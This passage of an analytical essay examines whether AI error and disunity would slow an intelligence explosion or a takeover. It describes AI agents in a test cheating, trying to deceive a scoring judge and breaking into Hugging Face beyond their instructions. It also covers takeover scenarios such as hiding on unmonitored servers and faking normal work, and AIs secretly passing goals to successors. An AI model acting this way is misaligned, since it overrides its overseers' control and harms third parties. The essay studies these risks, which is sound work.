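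Ordinary error seems more likely to shrink than to grow, because AIs can now complete much longer tasks than they could a year ago. If better AIs waste less of their work, the effect is the same as a higher λ. The exception is an error that every copy makes and none notices. If a model misjudges which lines of research are promising, more copies will put more work into the wrong ones, and the model may pass the misjudgement on to its successors.

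Mistakes also matter more if chips for experiments are scarcer than AI labour. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) report in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that the limited data suggest software alone can't produce an explosion if experiments need proportionally more computing as AI systems grow. It is unclear whether they do. Forethought suggests that abundant AI labour could get around the shortage by fixing bugs before an experiment starts, choosing experiments better and stopping each one as soon as its result is clear. AIs could do this only if they were more careful than the people they replaced.

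### What past research implies

Nobody has measured λ for a large population of AI researchers. Forethought instead uses the history of human research to estimate *r*, the number of times software doubles when total research effort doubles. In the growth equation, *r* is λ/β, so an explosion requires an *r* above 1. The central estimates are 1.4 for image recognition, 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming and 3.5 for programs that solve a certain type of logic problem. The first two happen to match the cases in the table where λ is 0.7 and 0.4. Even the image recognition estimate is uncertain, ranging from 0.8 to 2.4.

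Forethought raises these figures to account for improvements they leave out, such as new capabilities, and its best guess is between 1 and 4. It then lowers this to between 0.5 and 2, because past researchers had a growing supply of computing power, which AIs on fixed hardware would lack. The final range includes values well above and below the threshold.

The researchers whose progress these figures measure made mistakes, repeated one another's work and belonged to rival laboratories, so the estimates of *r* already include human error and division. If AIs are only as prone to these faults as people, there is no reason to lower the forecast. A lower forecast requires showing that AIs will be worse, and the most plausible reason they might be is that copies of an AI are alike. To bring an *r* of 1.4 down to 1, AIs would need a λ almost 30% lower than the human one. If *r* is actually 1.1,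 a reduction of 9% would be enough.

The philosopher David Thorstad argues in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024) that forecasts of machines quickly becoming orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average person rest on growth assumptions with too little support. Two of his reasons are that good ideas become harder to find and that a single bottleneck can hold back a whole process, and both would apply even if AIs never made mistakes or disagreed.

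Forethought's estimates partly address his criticism, because they measure how much harder ideas become to find and compare this with the growth in research effort. But they don't fully support the claim he criticises, because they mostly measure efficiency, which affects how quickly the number of AI workers could grow rather than how intelligent each could become. Ord calls the result a "labour explosion". He treats it as something of a lower bound, since AIs could also do research on becoming more intelligent, but says nobody has yet modelled an actual explosion of intelligence.

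More recent estimates make an explosion look more likely. Chan and colleagues report central values of *r* between 1.2 and 1.9 for three areas of AI research, and calculate that the pace of progress could rise tenfold within about 17 months of full automation. Eth and Davidson co-wrote the paper, so it isn't an independent check on Forethought. The 90% ranges for two of the three areas also extend below 1.

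The calculation uses a λ of 1.40 and a β of 1.01. This λ means that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast, whereas economists usually assume λ is at most 1, because researchers duplicate some of each other's work. If λ is 1 and *r* stays the same, the tenfold increase takes about 23 months, which is still very fast. The more serious problem is that the data come from years when computing power was growing quickly, which Chan and colleagues say would make the estimate of *r* too high for an explosion on fixed hardware.

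The estimates come from *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, in which Ho and Whitfill warn that the debate rests on shakier data and assumptions than most people realise. They are also based on research fields that grew far more slowly than an AI workforce would. Chan and colleagues roughly calculate that if OpenAI's AIs were as good as human experts and cost no more to run than current ones, its computers could already do the work of about 20 million researchers, whereas the leading companies employ thousands.

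A leap of that size could transform research even if λ were too low for an explosion. If a company went from 2,000 researchers to 20 million, progress would be 40 times as fast with a λ of 0.4, and about six times as fast with the λ of 0.19 from the copies example, at least until the company ran short of chips or had to wait for experiments. Forethought expects a smaller jump, with the doubling time falling from six months to one or two. But if the first doubling took one month and *r* were 0.7, software would still improve about thirtyfold in a little under a year before slowing down.

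### The time between generations

In the equation, *A* becomes infinite on a particular date when λ exceeds β. Probably nobody working on these models expects this to happen, since progress would meet physical limits first. Ord identifies an earlier obstacle. Improvement comes in steps, because each AI has to design, train and test the next, which takes what Ord calls the generation time. Growth can reach infinity by a fixed date only if the generation time shrinks towards zero quickly enough.

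Ord illustrates this with a model by the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, in which AIs design faster computers and then run on them. The first doubling of speed takes two years and each later doubling takes half as long as the one before, so an infinite number of doublings would finish after four years. But if no doubling can take less than a month, the series never finishes. After nearly four years, speed doubles every month, which is still a 4,096-fold increase in a year.

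Error and division could make the minimum generation time much longer. Developers need to test an unreliable AI thoroughly before they let it build a successor. If rival AIs or companies all have to approve the successor, they also need time to argue. If this took six months per generation and each generation doubled the speed, speed would increase only fourfold a year. Growth could still accelerate if each generation brought a larger improvement than the last, but only in widely spaced jumps. People would also have six months to examine each new system.

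AIs could shorten some of these delays. Forethought expects that AIs would use part of each efficiency gain to speed up training, and might find ways to improve existing systems without training new ones. Testing may be harder to speed up, especially testing for faults that appear only after months of use.

### An AI that won't build its successor

The legal scholar Peter Salib has argued that AIs may not want to improve themselves. People worry about building an AI more capable than they are because they can't be sure what it will want. An AI that understood this would have the same reason to worry about its successor, and might refuse to build one if it couldn't guarantee that the successor would share its goals. In that case, division between one generation of AIs and the next would slow progress.

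Suppose a successor would achieve the present AI's goals three times as well as the present AI if it shared them, and not at all if it didn't. The present AI should build it if the chance that it will share those goals is more than a third. An AI with good methods for shaping a successor's goals would go ahead, so the argument implies a delay while AIs look for such methods. An AI might also see building the successor as its best opportunity to pass on its goals secretly. Chan and colleagues list this kind of tampering among the dangers of automated research.

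Rivalry weakens an AI's reasons to refuse to build a more powerful successor. If a competitor is about to build one anyway, the present AI can't preserve its position by waiting. If refusing would leave it able to achieve its goals only half as well as before, it should build the successor when the chance that the successor shares its goals is more than a sixth. Without a binding agreement, several AIs could all build successors even if each would prefer that nobody did.

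The argument also assumes that the AI has lasting goals of its own and some control over what happens. A company that wants a better model can give the work to an AI that doesn't object, or train the reluctance out. A single AI in control of its own development could be cautious without falling behind, but AIs that serve competing companies probably could not.

### How division could speed research up

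Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026) argue in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion* that division is an advantage. In their view, earlier leaps in intelligence came from new ways of combining minds, such as language, writing and bureaucracy, and the next will come from vast numbers of people and AIs working together. They think the idea of one enormous mind improving itself is almost certainly wrong. They accept much of what critics of the singularity say about division, but they think conflict can aid progress.

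Evans and colleagues' main evidence comes from single models. Reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1 often write out something like a debate between different points of view, with questions and corrections. The team reports that this behaviour increased when training rewarded only correct answers, and that encouraging it made models more accurate. Useful disagreement of this kind would raise λ in the growth equation, because a second researcher who thinks differently contributes more than one who agrees.

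The voices in a model's reasoning share a goal and read every word the others write, and their debate ends when the model answers. Rival companies, by contrast, hide their results, repeat each other's failed experiments and compete for the same chips. Rivalry can still speed up progress by making each company work faster and spend more, and it may keep several approaches alive where a single authority would have backed one. Evans and colleagues don't measure speed, so we can't tell from their argument whether these benefits outweigh the waste. They also say that an intelligence explosion is "already here" in the debates inside reasoning models and in teams of agents, but both could exist without each gain bringing the next one sooner.

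### How far AIs have taken over AI research

It is hard to say how close an intelligence explosion is because definitions differ. In a METR note (2026), two researchers complain that people use the term "recursive self-improvement" in very different ways. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, a July 2026 paper they wrote with seven others, studies when AIs could make progress accelerate with no growth in human labour or computing power. Chan and colleagues report that it found the productivity gains from automation had not reached that threshold, but newer systems were probably approaching it.

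The figures that suggest the fastest change come from AI companies themselves. Anthropic reports that AIs wrote over 80% of its approved code in May 2026, up from a few per cent in January 2025. It also reports that by August 2026, Claude was doing 26% of the company's research and development with only high-level human supervision, up from about 1% a few months earlier. Anthropic used its own models for these ratings, and outsiders can't check them.

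Even if the 26% figure is accurate, it implies only a modest increase in speed. If AIs did 26% of the work instantly and the rest took as long as before, the work as a whole would go about 1.35 times as fast. AIs would have to do at least half the work to double the pace this way. The true gain could be larger, because AIs also help with the work that people lead, or smaller, because people have to check what the AIs do. Chan and colleagues describe AI progress over the last few years as rapid but largely steady.

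Published tests of AIs' ability to do research show mixed results. Chan and colleagues cite AIs that found better solutions than human experts to a problem in AI safety, and others that sometimes predicted more accurately which research ideas would work. One automated system produced a paper that passed peer review for a conference workshop, where standards can be lower than for the main conference. But current systems also cheat on tasks and misrepresent their work, and GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's debugging problems that experienced researchers can solve in hours or days. Some tentative projections suggest that by mid-2028 AIs will complete research projects that take people months, but they assume that a recent trend in time horizons will continue.

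The effect of division depends mostly on λ, which none of this measures. Trammell proposes giving larger and larger groups of agents the same well-defined problem, such as making a small language model faster to train, and recording how much each group achieves in a fixed time. If a thousand agents achieved barely more than a hundred did, that would strongly support the worry about near-identical researchers. Repeating the test with better coordination software, or with deliberately varied agents, would show how easily developers could fix the problem.

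## What error and division do to the prospect of AI taking control

Unlike an intelligence explosion, a takeover requires overcoming resistance, so the outcome depends on how united and competent the AIs are compared with the people and other AIs that oppose them.

### How much unity a takeover needs

Holden Karnofsky argues that AIs could defeat humanity through their numbers, without being exceptionally intelligent. He supposes that each AI can do only what a human remote worker could do. Such an AI would take far more computing power to train than to run. Drawing on a forecast by Ajeya Cotra, he estimates that whoever trained the first one, in about 2036, could use the same computing power to run several hundred million copies for a year. The copies would outnumber the American armed forces by more than a hundred to one and equal 5–10% of the world's working-age population. They could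 then earn money, rent more computers and grow to billions.

People could try to switch off AIs that sought control, so Karnofsky expects the AIs would behave well until they controlled some servers that nobody could shut down. Human allies might rent these servers for them, or the AIs might take over a company's data centre and fake the signs of normal work. He compares this to a revolution, in which discontented people avoid hopeless isolated attacks and wait until they see a chance to win together.

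Karnofsky assumes that the AIs will cooperate. He asks readers to imagine that people keep building AIs that work together to overthrow humanity, and he leaves for later the question of why they would. He makes the same assumption when he considers whether AIs belonging to many companies and governments would keep one another in check. He answers that if the AIs have different goals from people and are willing to cooperate against them, only the total strength of each side matters. That is true, but Hanson and others doubt that the AIs would be willing to cooperate. The assumption also affects whether the AIs could hide on secret servers, because people would use other AIs to search for them.

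How many AIs a takeover would need depends on what the other AIs do. Suppose strength simply adds up, and all AIs together are three times as strong as humanity. If the AIs outside the plot stay neutral, a third of all AIs would equal humanity in strength. If they defend people, the plotters would need two thirds. Once AIs are ten times as strong as humanity, these figures become 10% and 55%. A neutral majority therefore protects people less as AIs grow stronger, but a majority that defends them could still protect them.

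### Keeping a plot secret

Plotters also have to avoid discovery. Matthew Barnett, who writes about the economics of AI, argues in a comment on *Does AI risk "other" the AIs?* (Carlsmith 2024) that anyone planning a violent takeover has to tell others, any of whom might disagree and expose the plan. He compares AIs to clever people, who could perhaps defeat everyone else if they joined forces but have no shared reason to try. Similarly, an AI trained to catch deception has no obvious reason to side with a deceiver just because both are AIs.

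This argument is strong if AIs decide independently. If each of 1,000 participants has a 0.1% chance of exposing the plot, it stays secret with probability 0.999^1000, or about 0.37. With 10,000 participants, that probability is less than one in ten thousand. But if the participants are copies that all decide alike, they effectively make a single decision, and the plot stays secret with probability 0.999 however many there are.

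The number of independent decisions therefore matters more than the number of participants. If the 1,000 participants run on five different models, and all copies of a model decide alike, the plot has a 99.5% chance of staying secret. The chance of exposure would reach two in three only if each model had a 20% chance of giving the plot away. Having five models may protect even less than these figures suggest, since Kim and colleagues found that models from different companies make many of the same mistakes.

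Near-identical AIs may therefore all join a plot or all refuse. If developers reliably train a model to report plots, its copies can't conspire, because the first one approached will expose the plan. But if the training fails, there may be no honest copy to warn anyone. Inconsistency could make a plot harder to keep secret. If an AI kept changing its answers, as Claude Sonnet 4 did when asked about being disconnected, one copy in a thousand with a different answer could be enough to give the plot away.

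### Divided conquerors

We can use history to test the claim that people who quarrel and blunder can't conquer. *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover* (Kokotajlo, 2020) describes three conquests by Europeans who were fighting among themselves at the time.

Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men, in defiance of his superiors. While he was in the Aztec capital, the Spanish governor sent a force twice the size of his to arrest him. Cortés left 200 men behind, defeated the new arrivals and added the survivors to his army. By then the capital was rebelling, and he had to fight his way out with heavy losses. In 1521 he returned with about 1,000 Spaniards and at least 80,000 local warriors, many from peoples who resented Aztec rule, and took the city. The Spanish later broke their treaties with these allies and ruled them too.

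Francisco Pizarro arrived in the Inca empire with 168 soldiers during an Inca civil war. The Spaniards later fought their own civil war while putting down Inca rebellions, and they still defeated the Incas. The third commander, Afonso de Albuquerque, seized strategic ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal, usually with about a thousand European soldiers. He took one port, Malacca, against the orders of a Portuguese rival, and political enemies at home eventually had him demoted.

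Kokotajlo attributes these victories to slightly better technology and to greater skill in strategy and diplomacy, which the Europeans had gained from earlier conquests. He adds that he is not a historian, and that the conquerors were presumably "united in the ways that mattered". A reader objected that disease was a major cause. Kokotajlo replied that smallpox reached the Aztec capital only after Cortés had fled, that it also struck Cortés's allies, and that it played no part in the Indian Ocean. But smallpox did reach the capital before the final assault, and a plague was devastating the Incas when Pizarro landed, so disease may explain much of the two American victories.

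Even so, these conquests show that division and serious mistakes don't always prevent victory. The divisions among the conquered peoples mattered more than those among the Spaniards, since nearly all of Cortés's final army was local. If this carries over to AI, rival governments hoping to use AI against each other could help a takeover more than quarrels among the AIs would hinder it. Kokotajlo imagines a war in which people with AI advisers defeat people without them, and the advisers end up as the real rulers.

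However, AIs would start from a much weaker position than the conquistadors in one respect, because humans would have built them. The Aztecs couldn't inspect Cortés's plans, test a copy of him or retrain him. Hanson similarly objects to comparing people facing AI with horses facing humans, since horses did not build humans. The Spaniards also had a common language, religion and king, while AIs from rival companies might have much less to unite them.

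Three famous successes are also too few to show how often such attempts succeed. Another reader asked why small groups don't seize whole countries more often today, and suggested that stronger states would punish them. AIs attempting a takeover might face similar opposition from other AIs, if those others had reason to intervene.

### The attack on Hugging Face

The closest real case to a mass conspiracy among AIs happened in July 2026, when agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. In a report for METR, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) reconstruct what the agents did from their messages and private reasoning.

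OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents on a test of hacking skill. Each was supposed to work alone, attack a practice program through one specified flaw, and return a secret code as proof. The test's makers later estimated that 30–40% of the tasks were impossible. Agents that got stuck looked for ways to cheat, and some noticed that they could leave messages for one another in a shared store of software. More than 50 agents joined in within hours, and over five days about 1,200 exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

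The agents soon organised themselves. One agent, which had a large budget left, gave out roughly a tenth of all assignments while it was active, and others passed on parts of the work. They made rules about who controlled shared files and who could veto a risky step. On July 11, after one agent found a way into Hugging Face, hundreds dropped other projects to join the attack, and about 700 eventually took part. Most hoped to learn how the test was scored so they could fool the scoring program.

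#### A shared mistake

The attack grew out of an error. Within hours of setting up their message board, the agents worked out how to calculate the secret codes without solving their tasks. But they had read a paper about the test and believed that an automated judge would check how they had obtained the codes. Hundreds of agents spent days trying to deceive this judge. OpenAI wasn't using one, so they could have passed by handing in the codes.

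This case counts against the expectation that error will keep AIs harmless. If the agents had known the truth, they would have had much less reason to attack anyone. They shared the false belief, so working together gave them more power to act on it without correcting it. As far as Wijk and colleagues could tell, the agents never found a general way to fool the scoring system. They did, however, compromise another company's computers.

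The agents corrected some other errors. One predicted the next wave of computer resets from very little data, and when the resets didn't come on time, others quickly said so. The agents couldn't check their belief about the judge as easily.

#### Who joined and who refused

The difference between 1,200 and 700 does not mean that 500 agents refused. Wijk and colleagues looked at 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours before the attack began. More than 90% quickly joined, though some may have done so only briefly. At most about 50 of the 533 stayed out, most for unknown reasons.

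One agent refused to take part because it judged the attack malicious. Another kept using its stolen access but decided not to delete or restart Hugging Face's machines. A third wanted to email the owner of a private dataset and asked the group for permission, but ethical concerns stopped the plan. Such scruples rarely kept agents from taking part, even though many recognised that the attack was outside their instructions.

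*Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (Anderson, 2026), a review for the Cooperative AI Foundation, finds no evidence that any agent tried to report or stop the group. If each of the 700 attackers had an independent 1% chance of reporting the attack, the chance that none reported it would have been less than one in a thousand. Either the agents had almost no inclination to report the attack, or their decisions were closely linked.

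The three investigators may have missed some reports or refusals. They had six days at OpenAI and more than a thousand very long records, so they left most of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol. They caught these agents making errors and describing the attackers too charitably. About 5% of the attackers had also run on GPT-5.6 Sol, and the investigators couldn't rule out that the model had deliberately misled them.

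The high rate of participation also doesn't show how AIs in general would behave. Anderson points out that an agent was unlikely to find the message board unless it was already looking for a way to cheat. About 95% of the attackers ran on one internal OpenAI model known for its persistence, so their decisions were probably far from independent. OpenAI had also turned off its monitoring systems for these tests and was using models less inclined to refuse hacking tasks.

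#### How far their unity went

Even so, the agents united faster than the objection from factionalism implies. They had separate tasks, and nobody had told them to cooperate or even that they could. They were stuck on similar problems and could easily share what they learned, so they didn't need to read one another's code or merge their goals.

Some agents went beyond sharing and ran experiments that would help the others but probably make them fail their own tasks. Agents recruiting for these experiments looked for volunteers with little time left, and pressed reluctant ones by arguing that they had no chance of passing anyway. One agent hesitated to throw away its remaining budget, but concluded that fairness and the benefit to the others required it. According to Anderson, OpenAI believes that training agents to take orders from a coordinating agent helped cause this deference. If so,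 teaching AIs to work well in teams may also make them easier to recruit into a conspiracy.

The group still had many of the problems of a hastily formed human organisation. One agent proposed a high-stakes action, allowed about forty seconds for vetoes, and went ahead when none came. Another found that somebody had overwritten its work despite its order to leave the work alone. Some agents began to sign their messages with cryptographic keys after one accidentally posted in another's name and set off an unwanted action. But at least one agent acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

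None of these quarrels ended the attack. A large share of the agents, including the main coordinators, stopped at the same moment early on July 12, probably because something outside the group shut them down. Hugging Face locked out the rest the next day.

The attack is weak evidence that AIs would share a lasting aim. The agents were trying to pass a test, and the chief organiser seemed to stop pursuing Hugging Face when it found no link to the practice programs. The agents also had little to fight over, since giving another agent a useful file left the first no worse off. AIs that had seized a country would have to decide who controlled it. Nobody knows whether the group would have survived a dispute over something its members couldn't all have.

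Anderson expects groups of rogue AIs to develop more ambitious goals over time, because agents with ambitious goals need more help and so are more likely to form groups and spread their goals within them. Anderson also expects attempts to shut groups down to leave the most persistent and secretive ones. The agents at Hugging Face did look for help when they got stuck, but many were stuck because their tasks were impossible, not because their goals were especially ambitious. Anderson acknowledges that the group's goal stayed narrow.

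A more immediate danger is that the same situation could trigger the same behaviour in many AIs at once, without any long-standing plot. Agents at OpenAI had been making unauthorised message boards since at least May. On July 6 the company replaced the shared software store, which erased the messages in it, but new agents built another board within two days of the tests restarting. Anderson reports that Britain's AI Security Institute also found instances of Anthropic's Mythos 5 using public code repositories to coordinate across separate test runs. A group doesn't need loyal members or a continuous organisation if it forms again whenever its members meet the same obstacle.

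### Whether law among AIs would protect people

If AIs don't unite against people, their rivalry might protect us. Hanson compares living among vastly more capable AIs to choosing a country to retire in. Retirees may have few useful skills and may not share the local people's values, but they can live well if the law protects their savings. AIs with different goals would need laws and property rights to keep the peace among themselves. If the same laws covered people, an AI that robbed a person would weaken a system it relied on. Hanson therefore puts more weight on preserving legal institutions than on giving AIs the right values.

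Wei Dai replies that AIs able to coordinate well enough would no longer need those laws. If they could merge, they would have no disputes for courts to settle, and so no reason to keep the rules that happen to protect people. Preserving today's institutions would then be futile. But merging may be impossible for a long time, and until then rival AIs would need another way to settle disputes.

AIs could also keep laws among themselves and leave people out. European powers often fought one another, yet they divided up most of Africa largely without going to war over it. Their agreements kept the peace among them but did not protect Africans from conquest. Kokotajlo has used this comparison to argue against Hanson. He accepts that one group of AIs might at first want human allies against another, but argues that as AIs grew stronger, people would become more of a burden than a help, and a group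 might find it easier to win their support with false promises.

Hanson can answer that AIs, unlike European armies, will already be working for people under contract, so excluding people from the law would be messy. If a bank has both human and AI shareholders, for example, an AI that refused to repay its loan would also be robbing other AIs, who would then have a selfish reason to defend the bank.

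This protection would be weaker if humans and AIs came to own separate things. The effect of how much humans own is harder to predict. If people still owned half the world's property, robbing them would be very tempting. If they owned 1%, they would have little power to defend it, but AIs might decide that such a small gain was not worth alarming every other property owner.

Carlsmith thinks Hanson assumes too much. AIs trained to fit into the human economy may not have values like ours, and laws that restrain them while people control the police and armies may stop restraining them once AIs hold most of that power. Hanson is right that peace among rivals requires rules, but the rivals can choose whom the rules protect. People would be safer if they kept some power to enforce their own rights, or if some AIs valued those rights for their own sake.

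### Dangers from AIs that stay divided

AIs can harm people without uniting against them or wishing them ill. The agents that attacked Hugging Face had nothing against the company. They also hijacked a computer that an unrelated customer had rented elsewhere, because it gave them better internet access. A conflict between more powerful AIs could similarly damage power grids, hospitals or banks that one of them found useful.

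Kokotajlo has speculated that AIs might settle conflicts through hacking and manoeuvre, with the loser giving in and keeping a smaller share of influence. That would destroy less than a human war. But an AI that didn't care about people could gain an advantage over one that tried to avoid hurting them.

States may also go to war over AI before any AI has power of its own. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) argues that in a race between the United States and China to build machines cleverer than people, either country could fall behind, the rivalry could cause a war, and humanity could lose control of the machines.

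Several features of AI raise fears of war. Governments can count missiles far more easily than they can measure an AI's abilities, so both sides might expect to win. One side might also enter a crisis without knowing its rival had already hacked its systems. Faster warfare would leave less time to think and could tempt a weaker state to let AI decide when to launch nuclear weapons. The Soviet "dead hand" system is a precedent for automating such a decision.

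But Rendall and colleagues also note that AI could reduce misunderstandings and help states verify arms agreements. They cite Fearon, who doubts that even a superintelligence could overcome all the measures states might take to protect their nuclear weapons. Fear of a surprise attack could still make leaders fire too soon, whether or not such an attack would work.

A race would also encourage each side to neglect safety in order to stay ahead. Division among people can therefore increase the chance of the takeover that division among AIs is supposed to prevent.

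People can also exploit division among AIs. In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed that a hacking group it calls GTG-1002 had used Claude for espionage. As Anderson describes it, the group broke its campaign into tasks that looked harmless and had separate Claude agents carry them out. A single agent that saw the whole plan might have refused. The agents did not need to agree on anything, and keeping them ignorant of one another's work helped the hackers.

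#### Losing control without a plot

People could also hand control to AIs, which Jan Kulveit and colleagues called gradual disempowerment in a 2025 paper. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) describes an outcome in which humanity loses meaningful influence over the course of civilisation and has no realistic way to regain it, though people might still be alive and even prosperous.

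Rivalry could drive this process. Suppose one company has managers check every decision its AIs make, while a competitor lets its AIs act alone. If the second company is faster and cheaper and makes few costly mistakes, it will win customers, and the first will be under pressure to do the same. Armies and governments could face the same pressure from their rivals. This could happen even if the AIs didn't cooperate and each did exactly what its owner asked.

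Sienicki and Sienicki stress that delegation alone doesn't permanently disempower people. People still have control if they can reject an AI's decisions, replace it, or change the institutions that rely on it. Competition between AI suppliers may help, since a customer who can switch has some power over each of them. It helps less if every supplier offers an AI that nobody understands and the customer no longer has staff who could do the work.

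#### Accidents

Error-prone AIs could also cause disasters without pursuing any harmful goal. If AIs made ten million important decisions a day and one in a billion went disastrously wrong, there would be a disaster about every hundred days. Inconsistent errors are unlikely to add up to a coordinated seizure of power, but a single error could release a dangerous pathogen or shut down a power grid.

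Many organisations may come to rely on the same few models, so a single fault could affect them all at once. Sienicki and Sienicki count this among the ways a local failure could spread. They also distinguish severe disaster from extinction. Because people live in such varied places and conditions, some could probably survive and rebuild. Anyone who predicts extinction therefore has to explain why rescue, adaptation and recovery would all fail.

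Accidental failure alone therefore seems more likely to cause terrible but recoverable harm than to end human control for good. The danger would be greater in a society that had handed most of its essential work to AIs, because after a widespread failure too few people might know how to do that work.
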